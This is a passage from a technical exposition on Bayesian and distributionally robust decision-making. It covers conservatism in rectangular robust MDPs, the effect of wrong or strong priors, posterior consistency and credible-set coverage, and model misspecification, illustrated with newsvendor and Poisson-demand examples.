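| Credible L1 region, equal weights | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
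| Credible L1 region, weighted | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The quantile update was clearly better than the credible regions in the pest problem. In RiverSwim the difference was within the margin of error, and in the inventory problem weighted regions came within 1% of the quantile update.

### Why the plans stay cautious

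Even when the set for each state is the right size, the resulting plan is cautious, because the robust update adds up worst cases that are unlikely to occur together. Suppose a policy passes through 25 states in turn, without discounting, and each state's contribution to the return has an independent, roughly normal posterior with standard deviation $\sigma$. The total has a standard deviation of $5\sigma$, so its 5% quantile is about $8.2\sigma$ below the mean.

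A rectangular method with a union bound works at level $5\%/25 = 0.2\%$ in each state, so it subtracts $2.88\sigma$ per state, or $72\sigma$ in total. A margin of $0.33\sigma$ per state would be enough here. The rectangular margin is larger by a factor of 1.75 because of the union bound and by a further factor of 5 because the method adds the worst cases. Without the union bound, it would still subtract $41\sigma$ in total. If one shared parameter determined all 25 errors, the $0.33\sigma$ margin would be too small and the total of $41\sigma$ would be exactly right.

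Shared parameters cause a further problem. If one demand rate governs every stock level, a rectangular worst case can still assume high demand when the shelf is nearly empty and low demand when it is full, which no single rate produces. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that joint confidence regions and shared factors naturally lead to non-rectangular sets. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) calls rectangular sets potentially over-conservative in high-dimensional problems for the same reason. Behzadian and colleagues note that their safety theorem also covers joint regions, which need no union bound, but the simple update no longer solves the resulting problem.

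Collecting data during operation makes the plan less cautious. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) keeps a credible set of possible threat types for each location. The transition sets shrink as observations rule out types, but some caution remains because the method still uses the rectangular hull of these sets, which allows every combination of their members. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses a credible interval for the unknown parameter as the ambiguity set of a controller that replans at every step. The interval narrows around the true value if the posterior concentrates there.

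Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that the options for a better recursion are very limited. They treat the transition model as random and score a policy by a risk measure of its return. Under mild conditions, a Bellman recursion of the usual kind exists only if that risk measure is the worst case, the best case or the average, which rules out quantiles and CVaR.

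Even the average is correct only if nature draws new transition probabilities at every step. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process pays 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability $X$, uniform between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, averaging at each step gives $1/(1-0.45) \approx 1.82$. But if $X$ is fixed, the average return is $\int_0^1 dx/(1-0.9x) \approx 2.56$, because a process that has already continued several times probably has a high $X$. The recursion doesn't account for this. They suggest adding information about the past to the state, improving the policy directly by gradient methods, or applying a risk measure separately at each step.

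## How much does the prior matter when it includes the truth?

Data can overcome a prior that gives the true model a low probability, but not one that gives it zero. In the earlier example where half of all days are busy, the log-likelihood of a model that puts the share at three quarters falls behind that of the true model by about 0.144 a day on average. If the newsvendor considers only these two models, with prior odds of a million to one against the true one, the log-likelihood gap must reach $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$ to make the odds even, which takes about 96 days on average. At a billion to one, it takes about 144 days.

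### What a strong prior costs

In the Dirichlet model, the strength of a prior is its total number of pseudocounts, $\tau$. If $m$ is the prior mean and $\hat p$ the observed frequencies, the posterior mean is

$$\mu_N = \frac{\tau}{\tau+N}\,m + \frac{N}{\tau+N}\,\hat p.$$

Suppose a decision's expected cost is lower under $m$ than under the true distribution by an amount $\Delta$. On average, the prior then makes the estimated cost too low by $\tau\Delta/(\tau+N)$. The posterior standard deviation of the expected cost is about $\sigma/\sqrt{\tau+N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one day's cost. In posterior standard deviations, the error is therefore

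$$\frac{\tau\,\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau+N}}.$$

Once $N$ is much larger than $\tau$, quadrupling the data halves this error. An ambiguity set that extends two or three standard deviations from its centre can cover a moderate error, but it also has to cover the random variation in the sample.

Suppose the newsvendor's prior is equivalent to having seen 32 busy and 8 quiet days, while the true probability of a busy day is 0.45. An order of 20 then earns 45 on average, less than the 50 from an order of 10. After 20 real days, 9 of them busy, her posterior mean is 0.68 and the 5% quantile is 0.58. She orders 20 and believes with 95% probability that it earns at least 58 on average. If 45% of days continue to be busy, she switches to the smaller order after about 70 real days in total. With a uniform prior, she would have ordered 10 after the first 20 days.

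### Gupta's tests with wrong priors

Gupta tested wrong priors in his simulated portfolio problem, which had 72 equally likely months, 300 observations and a 3% limit on the CVaR. He put $\hat\tau$ pseudocounts on one month and one on each of the others. He chose the month so that a very large $\hat\tau$ would lead the investor to hold nothing, the portfolio with the worst true return. For each $\hat\tau$, he drew 1,000 samples and built portfolios from the near-optimal KL set.

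The portfolios broke the risk limit in more than the permitted 10% of samples only when $\hat\tau$ reached 175. An analyst who started with a uniform prior would have to observe that one month 174 times to arrive at this prior, so Gupta calculates its weight as 58% of the data's. That figure leaves out the uniform prior's own 72 pseudocounts, which bring the total to 246 imaginary observations against 300 real ones. At $\hat\tau = 300$, the portfolios' average return fell below that of portfolios built with the corresponding confidence-region set.

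A strong wrong prior does damage by moving the set off-centre, and its pseudocounts also shrink the set. At $\hat\tau = 175$, the squared radius of the KL set is $\ln(10)/546 \approx 0.0042$, compared with 0.0062 under the uniform prior, so the set is about 17% narrower. When Gupta kept $\hat\tau$ at 175 and increased the sample to 1,000, performance improved steadily.

He also drew 100 random priors at each of seven strengths, from 10% to 150% of the weight of the data, and tested each on 1,000 samples. The table gives results for the KL set at four of these strengths.

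| Prior strength | Average monthly return | Average CVaR (limit 3%) | CVaR that a tenth of the priors exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92% | 2.69% | 2.83% |
| 50% | 0.94% | 2.73% | 2.88% |
| 100% | 0.96% | 2.81% | 3.01% |
| 150% | 0.96% | 2.83% | 3.05% |

Most of these priors did little harm, and Gupta reports that the portfolios still did better than those from confidence regions. However, the test is mild because a random prior gives some months too much weight and others too little, so the errors partly cancel. For a fixed portfolio with a monthly standard deviation of $\sigma$, such a prior typically misjudges the average loss by about $\sigma/\sqrt{73} \approx 0.12\sigma$. Putting all the extra weight on one month can cause an error many times larger. The figures are averages over samples, so they do not show what share of samples broke the limit. At strengths of 100% and above,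 about a tenth of the priors broke it even on average.

All these priors gave positive weight to each of a finite number of outcomes. In that setting, *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) proves that if a prior puts at least some minimum weight on every reasonable region of the parameter space, its posterior concentrates near the observed frequencies for every possible sequence of data.

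### When wide support is not enough

The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. A posterior is consistent if it concentrates on the true distribution as data accumulate. Doob's theorem, from the 1940s, states that this happens for all parameters except a set with prior probability zero. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, calls this result completely satisfactory if a known random mechanism generates the parameter. An analyst who chose the prior for convenience needs to know for which parameters consistency fails.

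Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, describe an example that Freedman constructed. The outcomes are the positive integers, and the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

This is possible because a neighbourhood in the usual sense restricts the probabilities of only finitely many outcomes. Let $t_k$ be the true probability of an outcome above $k$. Let $P_k$ be a model that has the same shape as the truth up to $k$ and above it, but gives all outcomes above $k$ a total probability of only $e^{-3/t_k}$. For large $k$, the two distributions are almost identical on the first $k$ outcomes, but the KL divergence of the truth from $P_k$ is about

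$$t_k \ln\frac{t_k}{e^{-3/t_k}} \approx 3.$$

The divergence of the true geometric distribution from the wrong one is less than 3. Suppose the prior puts half its weight on the wrong distribution and divides the rest among $P_1, P_2, \dots$, with weights that fall fast enough as $k$ grows. Every neighbourhood of the truth contains some $P_k$. But as data accumulate, the likelihood of the wrong geometric distribution eventually exceeds that of each $P_k$, and the $P_k$ it has not yet overtaken have too little prior weight to affect the posterior much.

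Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 rules out such cases by requiring the prior $\Pi$ to give weight to every KL neighbourhood of the true distribution $P^*$:

$$\Pi\big(\{P : D_{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P) < \delta\}\big) > 0 \quad\text{for every } \delta > 0.$$

The argument compares how fast the likelihoods fall behind that of the truth:

1. Models within $\delta$ of the truth together keep a weight of at least roughly $\Pi_\delta\, e^{-\delta N}$, where $\Pi_\delta$ is their prior probability.
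2. Suppose statistical tests can distinguish the truth from all models outside a given neighbourhood, with error probabilities that fall exponentially. Those models then keep a weight of at most about $e^{-bN}$ for some $b > 0$.
3. Choose $\delta$ smaller than $b$. The ratio of the second weight to the first is at most about $e^{-(b-\delta)N}/\Pi_\delta$, which goes to zero.

A low prior weight $\Pi_\delta$ enters only as a constant, so it delays convergence without preventing it.

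Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *Continuous logistic Gaussian random measure fields for spatial distributional modelling* (2021) points out. Suppose demand is uniform between $\theta$ and $\theta+1$. Every other value of $\theta$ rules out some demand that the true value allows, so its model is infinitely far from the truth, and no continuous prior meets the condition. The posterior still narrows to the true value, because each observation excludes some parameters. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) also gives a model in which no prior meets the condition.

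Freedman designed his prior to fail, so Diaconis and Freedman also examined one that a practising statistician had proposed. The task is to estimate the centre $\theta$ of a symmetric distribution from observations $X_i = \theta + \epsilon_i$. The prior for $\theta$ is standard normal. The prior for the error distribution is a symmetric version of the Dirichlet process, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The Dirichlet process extends the Dirichlet prior to distributions on the whole real line.

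When no two observations coincide, the estimate of $\theta$ can behave almost as if the errors were known to be Cauchy, and settle where $\mathbb{E}\ln(1+(X-\theta)^2)$ is smallest. If the true centre is 0 and the errors are $+a$ or $-a$ with equal probability, for some $a > 1$, the minima are at $\pm\sqrt{a^2-1}$. With $a = 2$, the estimate is near 1.73 or −1.73, however large the sample. Diaconis and Freedman smooth the two-point distribution into a density with three peaks, the highest at the true centre, and the estimate still fails to converge to that centre. The sample mean and median both converge to it under this density.

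This prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood in the usual sense. But the Dirichlet process produces only discrete distributions, and a continuous true distribution has infinite KL divergence from each of them, so Schwartz's condition fails. In a discussion printed with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, Andrew Barron argued that the Dirichlet is a poor choice of prior here.

Seemingly harmless choices of prior can also cause inconsistency. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that adding some weight on a single distribution can make a consistent prior inconsistent. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies a regression with a growing number of yes-or-no variables. Normal priors always lead to the right function there, but flat priors are usually inconsistent.

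Diaconis and Freedman suggest checking a prior with the "what if" method, in which the analyst invents data, computes the posterior and asks whether she would accept it. For an ambiguity set, she could simulate data from the demand distributions that worry her most and count how often the set's worst-case cost falls below the true cost.

### Credible sets that shrink too fast

Even a consistent posterior can be overconfident when there are infinitely many parameters. A standard test case is the white noise model, in which the analyst observes

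$$X_k = \theta_k + \frac{Z_k}{\sqrt N}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots,$$

with independent standard normal errors $Z_k$. The $\theta_k$ might describe a demand curve as a sum of waves, with faster waves at higher $k$. Give each $\theta_k$ a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\tau_k$. The posterior mean is $N X_k/(N+\tau_k)$ and the posterior variance is $1/(N+\tau_k)$, so the prior acts like $\tau_k$ imaginary observations of zero. If $\tau_k$ grows with $k$, the prior outweighs the data for all but finitely many waves, however large $N$ is.

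Suppose $\tau_k = k^3$, the truth is $\theta_k = 1/k$ and $N$ is one million. The data outweigh the prior only for the first 100 waves. The 95% credible ball has radius about 0.012, but its centre is about 0.09 from the truth, so the ball almost never contains the truth. As $N$ grows, the radius shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$, but the distance from the centre to the truth shrinks only like $N^{-1/6}$. The posterior therefore converges to the truth, but the coverage of its credible balls goes to zero. This prior meets Schwartz's condition, because the KL divergence in this model is proportional to squared distance.

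The prior assumes a smoother curve than the true one. A rougher prior, $\tau_k = k^{1.5}$, gives a radius of about 0.16 and a centre about 0.09 from the truth, so the ball contains the truth. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten describe the same pattern in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (2013), where credible sets typically have good coverage if the prior is less smooth than the truth but can have zero coverage otherwise. They cite Freedman's 1999 work on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem among the early negative examples.

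Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, found that posterior regions can have very low coverage even when the true parameter is drawn from the prior. For almost every such parameter, the coverage of a variety of posterior regions tends to be above the stated level but falls below any given positive number at infinitely many sample sizes. Coverage averaged over the prior can still be exact at each sample size, because the low coverage occurs at different sample sizes for different parameters.

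Later work restored coverage in several ways:

- **A slightly rougher prior.** According to *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016), this gives good coverage in the white noise model with sets of the best possible order of size, if the analyst knows how smooth the truth is.
- **A larger ball.** *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) describes multiplying the radius of the credible ball by an inflation factor.
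- **A restricted claim.** If the analyst has to learn the smoothness from the data, a second discussion of the same paper explains, good coverage can hold only for a subset of the possible parameters.

An ambiguity set may not need to contain the whole curve. Suppose a decision's expected cost is $\sum_k \theta_k/k^2$, which depends mostly on the first few waves. In the example with $\tau_k = k^3$, the prior shifts the estimate of this cost by about 0.12 posterior standard deviations, so a bound on this one cost keeps roughly its stated coverage.

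### Are Bayesian conclusions brittle?

A different concern is that small changes to the model might change the posterior completely. Diaconis and Freedman kept the models fixed and measured sensitivity to the prior. To first order, a small change in the prior is multiplied in the posterior by at most the highest likelihood divided by the average likelihood under the prior. For the newsvendor with 14 busy days in 20 and a uniform prior, this factor is 4.0, so moving 1% of the prior probability changes at most about 4% of the posterior. The factor is large when the data are very unlikely under the prior.

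Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan also consider changes to the models in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013). They find that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, but could be generically brittle for continuous quantities. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), they prove that a model can be as close as desired to the true distribution in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event) and still make the largest possible prediction error, however many observations are made at finite precision.

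For example, suppose a fuel vendor models daily demand as exponential with an unknown mean, and reads a demand of 12.345 litres from a meter that is precise to a thousandth of a litre. Whatever the mean, the model gives this reading a probability of at most 0.00003. Now suppose every model with a mean below 1,000 litres is changed so that this reading is impossible, and the lost probability is spread over other readings. Each model changes by at most 0.00003 in total variation, but the posterior now gives probability 1 to means of at least 1,000 litres, and further observations cannot reverse this.

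One objection is that whoever makes this change has to know the demand reading in advance. If the vendor had fixed the altered models before seeing any data, a day's demand would trigger the failure with probability at most 0.00003. The result therefore describes the worst model near hers, given the data, and gives little information about how often an ordinary modelling error would mislead her.

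A second objection concerns the measure of closeness. The altered models are close to the originals in total variation but infinitely far from the truth in KL divergence, because they rule out a reading that occurs. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014) uses Pinsker's inequality in a proof. The inequality implies that two distributions with a small KL divergence also have a small total variation distance, but the converse is false, and the example relies on this.

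A stricter measure of closeness gives less protection as the number of observations grows. Suppose every altered model gives each outcome a probability within 1% of the original. The odds between any two parameters can then change by a factor of at most $(1.01/0.99)^N$, which is about 1.5 after 20 observations but almost 500 million after 1,000. Multiplying likelihoods lets the posterior learn from many small differences, but it also accumulates small errors in the model. Owhadi and colleagues call learning and robustness antagonistic for this kind of reason, and ask whether Bayesian inference lacks a stability condition like those used to solve differential equations numerically.

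Recording less detail makes the fuel example harder to construct. If the vendor rounds demand to the nearest litre, the reading of 12 has a probability of up to about 3%. Making that reading impossible would then take a change a thousand times larger, which she could detect from a few months of sales.

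## What happens when the prior excludes the truth?

If the prior gives the true model zero probability, the ambiguity set can go on shrinking around a wrong model as data accumulate.

### Why zero stays zero

Let $A$ be a region of parameter values with zero prior probability. By Bayes' rule, its posterior probability is

$$\Pr(\theta\in A\,|\,\text{data}) = \frac{\int_A f(\text{data}\,|\,\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_\Theta f(\text{data}\,|\,\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

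The prior density is zero almost everywhere in $A$, so the numerator is zero however high the likelihood is there. As long as the denominator is positive, the posterior probability of $A$ is exactly zero. This holds for any sample size, and the observations need not be independent.

A prior excludes a parameter value when it gives zero probability to some whole neighbourhood of that value, so that the value lies outside the prior support. Giving zero probability to the value alone does not exclude it. For example, a uniform prior gives zero probability to $q = 0.7$ exactly, but it gives positive probability to every interval around 0.7, and the posterior can concentrate there.

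Suppose the newsvendor is convinced that between 60% and 95% of days are busy and puts a uniform prior on that range, while the true share is 45%. After 1,000 days, 450 of them busy, 95% of her posterior lies between 0.600 and 0.605. At every share she allows, an order of 20 earns an average profit of at least 60 a day. She therefore keeps ordering 20 and earns an average of 45 a day, although an order of 10 would earn 50.

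If the true distribution lies at a positive distance from the model family and the prior puts all its weight on that family, so does the posterior, which can therefore never be consistent (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*).

### What the set can still contain

An ambiguity set can contain models that have zero posterior probability. Suppose the newsvendor's prior allows only two values of $q$, 0.25 and 0.75, while the true value is 0.5. A convex set that contains both values also contains every value between them, including the truth. This protection is unreliable because, after 100 days, one of the two values has more than 95% of the posterior probability in about 76% of samples, and a 95% credible region can then consist of that value alone.

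A set can also extend past the edge of the prior support. Gupta's general ellipsoid reaches 4.36 posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean, whether or not the prior allows the values there. For the newsvendor with 1,000 days of data, it reaches down to about 0.595, still far from 0.45. The posterior feasibility guarantee does not require this extension, because the smallest closed convex set that contains the prior support already has the guarantee at every level.

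An ambiguity set built from averages of models can contain distributions outside the model family. For example, an average of two different Poisson distributions is not Poisson. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, build such sets by weighting the models with distorted versions of the posterior. But the distortion gives no weight to a region with zero posterior probability, and if every model in the family gives an outcome zero probability, so does every average of them.

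Sets built from just the posterior and the family can therefore contain only members of the family and averages of them. The two cases below show what this leaves out. In the first, the family omits an outcome, and in the second, it allows every outcome but gives some the wrong probabilities.

### A cost missing from the list

Suppose a firm believes that a daily cost can only be 1, 2 or 3, and puts a Dirichlet prior on the three probabilities. In reality the cost is 1,000 with probability 1%, and otherwise 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely. The true average cost is

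$$0.99\times 2 + 0.01\times 1000 = 11.98.$$

Even the largest ambiguity set in the family contains only distributions on the three known values. The highest average cost under any of them is 3, when the cost is 3 every day, so no radius can bring the bound near 11.98. If an insurer offered to take over the cost for 4 a day, the firm would refuse, whichever of these sets it used.

The balls in Bayesian DRO do not help either. Shapiro and colleagues restrict them to distributions that give zero probability to anything the model rules out, so the average of the worst cases only approaches 3 as the radius grows.

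The event has a $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$ chance of not appearing in 100 observations, and the firm would need 299 observations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it doesn't appear, the costs look as they would if the firm's model were correct, so no test of the model against the data could detect the problem. The ambiguity set still tightens as data accumulate. With a uniform prior and roughly equal counts of the three costs, the worst average cost over Gupta's KL set at $\varepsilon = 5\%$ is about 2.2 after 100 days.

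When the cost of 1,000 finally occurs, every model gives it likelihood zero. The numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule are both zero, so the posterior is undefined. Kleijn and van der Vaart define 0/0 as 0, which would give every region zero probability. Their theorems avoid this case by requiring that the truth have a finite KL divergence from the closest model. The firm learns that its model is wrong, but only after paying the 1,000. If it deletes the observation as a recording error, it keeps its earlier posterior and continues updating it as before.

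### Geometric demand and a Poisson model

A wrong shape is harder to notice than a missing outcome. Suppose daily demand follows a geometric distribution with mean 10,

$$P(\xi = k) = \tfrac{1}{11}\big(\tfrac{10}{11}\big)^k, \qquad k = 0,1,2,\dots,$$

while the vendor's model is a Poisson distribution with unknown mean $\lambda$. Both allow every whole number, so Bayes' rule never breaks down. But the variance of geometric demand is 110, and a Poisson distribution with the same mean has a variance of only 10.

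Under the true distribution, the average Poisson log-likelihood of one day's demand is $10\ln\lambda - \lambda$ plus a constant. This is highest at $\lambda = 10$, so the closest Poisson model has the correct mean, but it is still far from the truth. Its log-likelihood is lower than the true geometric distribution's by an average of about 3.13 per day, so after ten days the geometric likelihood would typically be tens of trillions of times higher.

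The posterior does not reflect how poorly the whole family fits the data, because Bayes' rule divides by the family's total likelihood, which cancels any shortfall that all the models share. Only differences between models move the posterior. For example, the log-likelihood of a Poisson model with mean 12 falls behind that of the model with mean 10 by an average of 0.18 a day. The posterior therefore concentrates on $\lambda = 10$, as it would if demand really were Poisson.

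The set then shrinks to a single distribution, under which the probability of demand above 20 is 0.16%. The true probability is 13.5%, about 85 times as high.

The harm from a wrong model depends on the decision. With the earlier costs of 3 for an unsold unit and 8 for a unit of unmet demand, the Poisson model leads to an order of 12, and the best order is 13. The error does little damage here, as in Shapiro and colleagues' test with a wrong family. But if the vendor must have enough stock on 95% of days, the Poisson model with mean 10 calls for 15 units, while geometric demand requires 31. With 15 units, she runs out on about 22% of days. After 100 days of data with an average demand of 10, planning for the worst case in a 95% credible interval adds only one unit.

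A wrong model can also get one quantity right in far richer settings, such as regression with an unknown curve. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normal errors can still recover the true curve, as least squares can. An ambiguity set built from that posterior would be sound for a decision that depends only on the curve, but could be badly wrong for one that depends on how often large errors occur.

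Learning can even make the vendor's forecast worse. Suppose her prior for $\lambda$ is exponential with mean 10. The average of the Poisson models over this prior is the geometric distribution with mean 10, so before she sees any data she puts the probability of demand above 20 at the correct 13.5%. After 100 days with an average demand of 10, she puts it at 0.17%. Under her model, the wide spread comes from uncertainty about one fixed $\lambda$, which data remove, but real demand continues to vary that widely from day to day.

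### The closest model in the family

The convergence to $\lambda = 10$ is an example of a general result that Robert Berk published in 1966. Shapiro and colleagues prove a version with conditions that are easy to check. Let $Q_*$ be the true distribution and let

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Q_*}[\ln f(\xi\,|\,\theta)]$$

be the average log-likelihood of one observation. The divergence of the truth from the model $P_\theta$ is a constant minus $\psi(\theta)$, so the closest models are the ones with the highest $\psi$. For any gap $\epsilon > 0$, let $V_\epsilon$ be the set of parameters for which $\psi$ is at least $\epsilon$ below its maximum. Their Lemma 3.1 states that, for any $0 < \beta < \alpha < \epsilon$, with probability one,

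$$\sup_{\theta\in V_\epsilon} p(\theta\,|\,\text{data}) \;\le\; \frac{e^{-N(\alpha-\beta)}}{\kappa(\beta)}$$

once $N$ is large enough. Here $\kappa(\beta)$ is the volume of the set of parameters for which $\psi$ is within $\beta$ of its maximum. The proof compares each parameter with a closest one, $\theta^*$:

1. By the law of large numbers, the log-likelihood divided by $N$ approaches $\psi(\theta)$. The parameter set is compact, so this happens uniformly. The prior density lies between two positive constants, so its effect, divided by $N$, disappears. The posterior density anywhere in $V_\epsilon$ is therefore eventually at most $e^{-N\alpha}$ times the density at $\theta^*$.
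2. The density at $\theta^*$ cannot be too high. Parameters within $\beta$ of the maximum have at least $e^{-N\beta}$ times that density, and their total probability cannot exceed 1, so the density at $\theta^*$ is at most $e^{N\beta}/\kappa(\beta)$.

Multiplying the two bounds gives the lemma. The posterior probability of $V_\epsilon$ therefore goes to zero for every $\epsilon$. By Theorem 3.1, a draw from the posterior gets arbitrarily close to the set of closest parameters. If there is only one closest parameter, it is the pseudo-true parameter, and the posterior converges to it.

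The theorem requires a convex, compact parameter set, and both the truth and every model must give positive density to every possible outcome. The missing cost of 1,000 violates the second condition. The Poisson vendor meets both conditions if she restricts $\lambda$ to a range such as 0.1 to 100. The newsvendor who ruled out shares below 0.6 also meets them if the parameter set is the range she allowed. Her pseudo-true parameter is 0.6, the allowed value closest to 0.45.

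If several models are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. This can happen to the newsvendor who allows only 0.25 and 0.75 when the truth is one half, because each model's log-likelihood falls behind the truth's by an average of 0.144 a day. Her log-odds for 0.75 over 0.25 are $\ln 3$ times the excess of busy days over quiet ones. This excess is a random walk, so over a long enough period she becomes almost certain of one model, then of the other, and keeps switching forever.

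Van Oosten and Wang prove that when the posterior concentrates on one parameter, and the models vary continuously with the parameter, the distributions in their ambiguity sets all converge to that parameter's model in total variation. If the family contains the truth, the set narrows to the true distribution. The vendor's family excludes the truth, and the set narrows to a Poisson distribution that gives 91% probability to demand between 6 and 16, when the true probability is 37%.

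### Credible intervals with the wrong width

Even for the mean, which the Poisson model gets right in the limit, the credible interval is misleading at every large sample size. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extend the normal approximation to the case where the truth is outside the family. Under regularity conditions and with a unique pseudo-true parameter $\theta^*$,

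$$\sup_B\Big|\Pr(\theta\in B\,|\,\text{data}) - \mathcal N\big(\hat\theta_N,\,(N V)^{-1}\big)(B)\Big| \to 0$$

in probability, where $\hat\theta_N$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and $V$ is the second derivative of the KL divergence at $\theta^*$. Over repeated samples, however, the estimate varies around $\theta^*$ with approximate covariance

$$\frac{1}{N}\,V^{-1} D\, V^{-1},$$

which statisticians call the sandwich covariance. Here $D$ is the covariance of the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood at $\theta^*$. When the model is correct, $V$ and $D$ are equal and the two covariances agree. Otherwise the credible region has the right centre but generally the wrong width.

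For the vendor, $V = 10/10^2 = 0.1$ and $D = 110/10^2 = 1.1$. Her posterior variance is therefore about $10/N$, while the variance of her estimate over repeated samples is $110/N$. The estimate varies $\sqrt{11}\approx 3.3$ times as much as she thinks. In large samples her 95% credible interval covers the true mean with probability

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{11}}\right) - 1 \approx 45\%,$$

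where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The table assumes a weak prior and an average demand of exactly 10, and uses the normal approximation throughout.

| Days of data | 95% credible interval for the mean | Interval wide enough to cover it 95% of the time | Highest probability of demand above 20 in the credible set (truth: 13.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.61–11.39 | 5.40–14.60 | 0.68% |
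| 100 | 9.38–10.62 | 7.94–12.06 | 0.32% |
| 1,000 | 9.80–10.20 | 9.35–10.65 | 0.20% |

Reaching 95% coverage would require extending the interval to 6.5 posterior standard deviations, which leaves a posterior probability of less than one in ten billion outside it. One-sided bounds are also affected. The upper limit of Gupta's asymptotically optimal set at $\varepsilon = 5\%$ falls below the true mean in about 31% of samples.

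Misspecification can also make credible sets too large. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and the true standard deviation is $\sigma$. A credible interval of nominal level 95% covers the true mean in about 30% of samples if $\sigma = 5$, and in more than 99.9% if $\sigma = 0.5$. In the second case the decision-maker is safe but more cautious than she needs to be. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for models with several layers of parameters, where credible sets may be overconfident or conservative depending on the true distribution.

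*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) removes the usual smoothness conditions when the log-likelihood is concave in the parameter and the prior is log-concave. The Poisson model has a concave log-likelihood, so the vendor's problem does not come from an irregularity in her model. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level even when the wrong model identifies the quantity of interest, as the Poisson model does for the mean.

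### What learning removes and what it leaves

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure separately how much a decision's expected cost depends on the posterior and on the models. They combine the two kinds of ball that Shapiro and colleagues treat separately, one of radius $\varepsilon$ around the posterior and one of radius $\delta$ around each model. For small φ-divergence balls the two margins add up. With $\mu_\theta$ and $\sigma_\theta$ again the mean and standard deviation of the cost under $P_\theta$, the worst-case cost is approximately

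$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta|\text{data}}[\mu_\theta] \;+\; \sqrt{\delta}\,\underbrace{\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\phi''(1)}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta|\text{data}}[\sigma_\theta]}_{\text{likelihood sensitivity}} \;+\; \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\underbrace{\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\phi''(1)}}\;\mathrm{sd}_{\theta|\text{data}}(\mu_\theta)}_{\text{posterior sensitivity}}.$$

With KL divergence, $\phi''(1) = 1$. For the newsvendor's order of 20 after 14 busy days in 20, posterior sensitivity is 13.7 and likelihood sensitivity is 64.2. After 2,000 days with the same share of busy days, posterior sensitivity falls to 1.4, while likelihood sensitivity is 64.8. As the posterior narrows to a point, posterior sensitivity goes to zero, but likelihood sensitivity remains unless the cost does not vary under the models in the posterior's support.

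Gotoh and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who chooses a price $p$. Demand is normal with mean $a + bp$ and a known standard deviation of 3, and she is uncertain about $a$ and $b$. At a price of 5, which maximizes her expected revenue, their formulas give a likelihood sensitivity of 21.2 whatever the posterior variance. Posterior sensitivity is 88.5 under their baseline posterior, halves when the posterior variance is a quarter of the baseline, and is zero when she knows $a$ and $b$. The baseline is rather extreme, since it gives a 42% probability that raising the price increases demand.

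The two measures show how much the cost would change after a small change in the posterior or the models, but they do not estimate how wrong the models are. The Poisson vendor's likelihood sensitivity would be almost the same if demand really were Poisson. In the missing-cost example, the likelihood sensitivity at equal probabilities is only 1.15, because the cost hardly varies among 1, 2 and 3. A firm relying on this figure would conclude that its exposure to a wrong model was small.

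### The same gap in frequentist sets

Frequentist sets over the same family leave out the same distributions. Gupta's first assumption is that the true distribution is $P_{\theta^*}$ for some $\theta^*$ in $\Theta$. His frequentist and posterior guarantees cover only parameters in $\Theta$, so neither applies to a distribution outside the family.

In the missing-cost example, a φ-divergence confidence region over the three known costs also has a worst average of at most 3. Gupta notes that the frequentist guarantee for these sets assumes a known, finite list of outcomes. A ball around the observed frequencies that only reweights past observations, like Lam's, needs no such list. In 37% of samples of 100, the cost of 1,000 has not yet occurred, and the worst average over the ball is also at most 3. Once that cost occurs, the ball includes it, but the firm's posterior is undefined.

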